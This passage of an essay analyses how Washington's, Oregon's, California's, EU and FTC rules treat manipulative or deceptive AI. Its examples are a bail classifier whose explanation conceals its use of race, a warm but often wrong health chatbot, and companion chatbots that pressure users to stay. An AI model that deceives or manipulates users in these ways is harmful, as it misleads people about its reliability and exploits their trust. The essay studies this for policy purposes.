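A breach of Washington's AI companion chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue over breaches. But the consumer protection act generally requires an injury to business or property, so a family may find it easier to recover a subscription fee than damages for a teenager's distress.

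California's law on companion chatbots lacks Washington's and Oregon's stronger rules against manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's law as the most limited of the three and the most focused on disclosure. Oregon's law takes effect on the same day as Washington's but covers a narrower range of chatbots.

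Critics attacked the Washington bill from both sides before it passed. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation objected to the bill's vague definitions and asked for objective requirements based on concrete product features. The objection is fair for "excessive praise", since nobody knows how many compliments are excessive. A ban on saying "don't leave me" would be easier to test, but a company could comply and still have its chatbot pressure users to stay in other ways, such as by sighing.

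In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus argued that the bill did too little. He told legislators that a chatbot's use of the first person is the most powerful manipulative technique, and that a notice every three hours couldn't counter it. The bill's list of manipulative techniques left it out, and the final list does too. His claim that this technique is the most powerful needs evidence, but Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that labelling a reply as an AI's didn't weaken its influence, which gives some support to his doubt about notices.

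### A bail tool and a health chatbot

Two designs show how these rules work in practice. The first is Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail classifier, which relied on race and gender but came with an explanation that mentioned neither. The second is a warm chatbot that gives health advice, remembers its users and is often wrong.

| | Bail tool with a misleading explanation | Warm health chatbot that is often wrong |
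|---|---|---|
| **EU ban on manipulation** | Perhaps, if it leads judges to jail people they would have released | Perhaps, if serious harm is likely and the company did too little to prevent it |
| **EU duty to counter automation bias** | Yes, from December 2027 | From August 2028, if it counts as a high-risk medical device |
| **EU duty to say that it is AI** | No, because it doesn't converse with anyone | Yes, since August 2026 |
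| **FTC's deception test** | Yes, if the vendor tells courts that it ignores race | Yes, if the company overstates its accuracy |
| **Washington's chatbot law** | No | Yes, but the law doesn't require accurate answers |

The bail tool's explanation could well count as a deceptive technique. It matched nearly all of the classifier's decisions, but the European Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading under EU consumer law if a company presents it in a distorting way. A judge who would refuse to use a tool that relied on race can't do so if the explanation hides that reliance. In the study, the explanation made law students far more willing to trust the model.

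Harm is difficult to prove. A defendant who spends months in jail may lose his job and his home, which is surely significant harm, but the regulator has to connect it to the explanation. If the judge would have jailed the same people without the tool, the vendor has deceived her without causing the harm that the ban requires. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(d), may be easier to use if the tool predicts crimes solely from people's profiles or personality traits, because it applies regardless of what anyone believed about the tool.

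In the United States, the Evolv case suggests that the FTC can act when a vendor misleads a public institution. The defendant himself can't sue under the FTC Act, which only the agency enforces.

The Commission says a chatbot that makes things up by accident may fall outside the ban on deception, especially if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. But the Commission assumes the system isn't intended or deployed for sensitive matters such as health, so a company that markets a chatbot for medical advice can't count on the same leniency.

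Suppose the chatbot tells a woman with cancer that ginger works better than chemotherapy, and she stops her treatment. If the company knew that the chatbot's friendly manner made people believe false answers and did little about it, there would be a good case that the company broke the ban, even though it never meant to hurt her. If the chatbot used the same technique to persuade her to take ginger for a cold, there would be no case.

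The company also has to tell her that she is talking to an AI. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). She probably knew already that it was an AI, but she needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong about cancer, and neither this rule nor Washington's requires the company to tell her.

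### Manipulation without significant harm

European law treats the two ginger cases differently, but on most ethical views the company did much the same wrong in both and was luckier in one. The European Commission says the ban protects people's autonomy and dignity, yet the ban allows companies to undermine people's autonomy as long as serious harm isn't likely.

In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking. The ban doesn't apply, because a smoker's temporary discomfort is minor compared with the benefit to his health. The Commission doesn't say whether he agreed to the subliminal messages. If he did, he has little to complain about. Otherwise, the company acted lawfully but treated him, as Mills might say, as something to operate.

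Even so, there are good reasons for a harm threshold. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some definitions include wearing a smart suit to an interview. A company shouldn't risk a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover over a disputed definition. Serious harm is also easier to recognise than a violation of autonomy, and the threshold lets regulators concentrate on the cases that matter most.

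Other European laws cover some of what the ban leaves out. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices even when they don't cause significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. So a customer may still have a remedy if an insurer's chatbot misleads them about a small benefit.

The doctor is less well protected. The EU's main law against unfair commercial practices covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it doesn't cover her use of the software at work. Rules on misleading advertising may apply to what the vendor told the hospital when it sold the product. But if the screen later misleads her in ways that do no serious harm, she has little recourse beyond the hospital's contract with the vendor.

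A threshold also deals badly with small harms to many people. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a million users into spending €5 each on something useless. The company gains €5 million, but no one suffers significant harm. The Commission tells regulators to consider how many people a practice affects, but it also says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, which a €5 loss hardly is. The authorities might be able to act under consumer law if they notice the practice.

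Rare but grave harms fit the ban better. Suppose a health chatbot answers 100,000 questions and 2,000 of its answers are dangerously wrong. Yazan and colleagues' estimate would roughly imply that people accept half of those wrong answers when the chatbot's tone is neutral and two-thirds when it is warm. Warmth would then lead people to accept about 333 more dangerous answers. None of those 333 people could prove that the tone made the difference, but a regulator wouldn't need them to, because an experiment could show that serious harm was likely. The company is best placed to run that experiment, but it could avoid unfavorable results by not running it.

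Extending the stricter American rules for minors to everyone would avoid the problem of proving harm, but adults may want things from a chatbot that legislators disapprove of. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes chatbot laws as attempts "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", and a lonely widower might reasonably object to the state deciding how affectionate his chatbot may be. That objection doesn't apply to a rule that the chatbot mustn't lie to him, or that its maker must test whether affection makes him believe its mistakes.

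Requiring proof of serious harm therefore seems right for a ban with very large fines, but too strict for the law as a whole. Making companies test for misplaced trust and publish the results would cost them far less than a ban, so legislators could impose that duty without first proving that anyone had been harmed.
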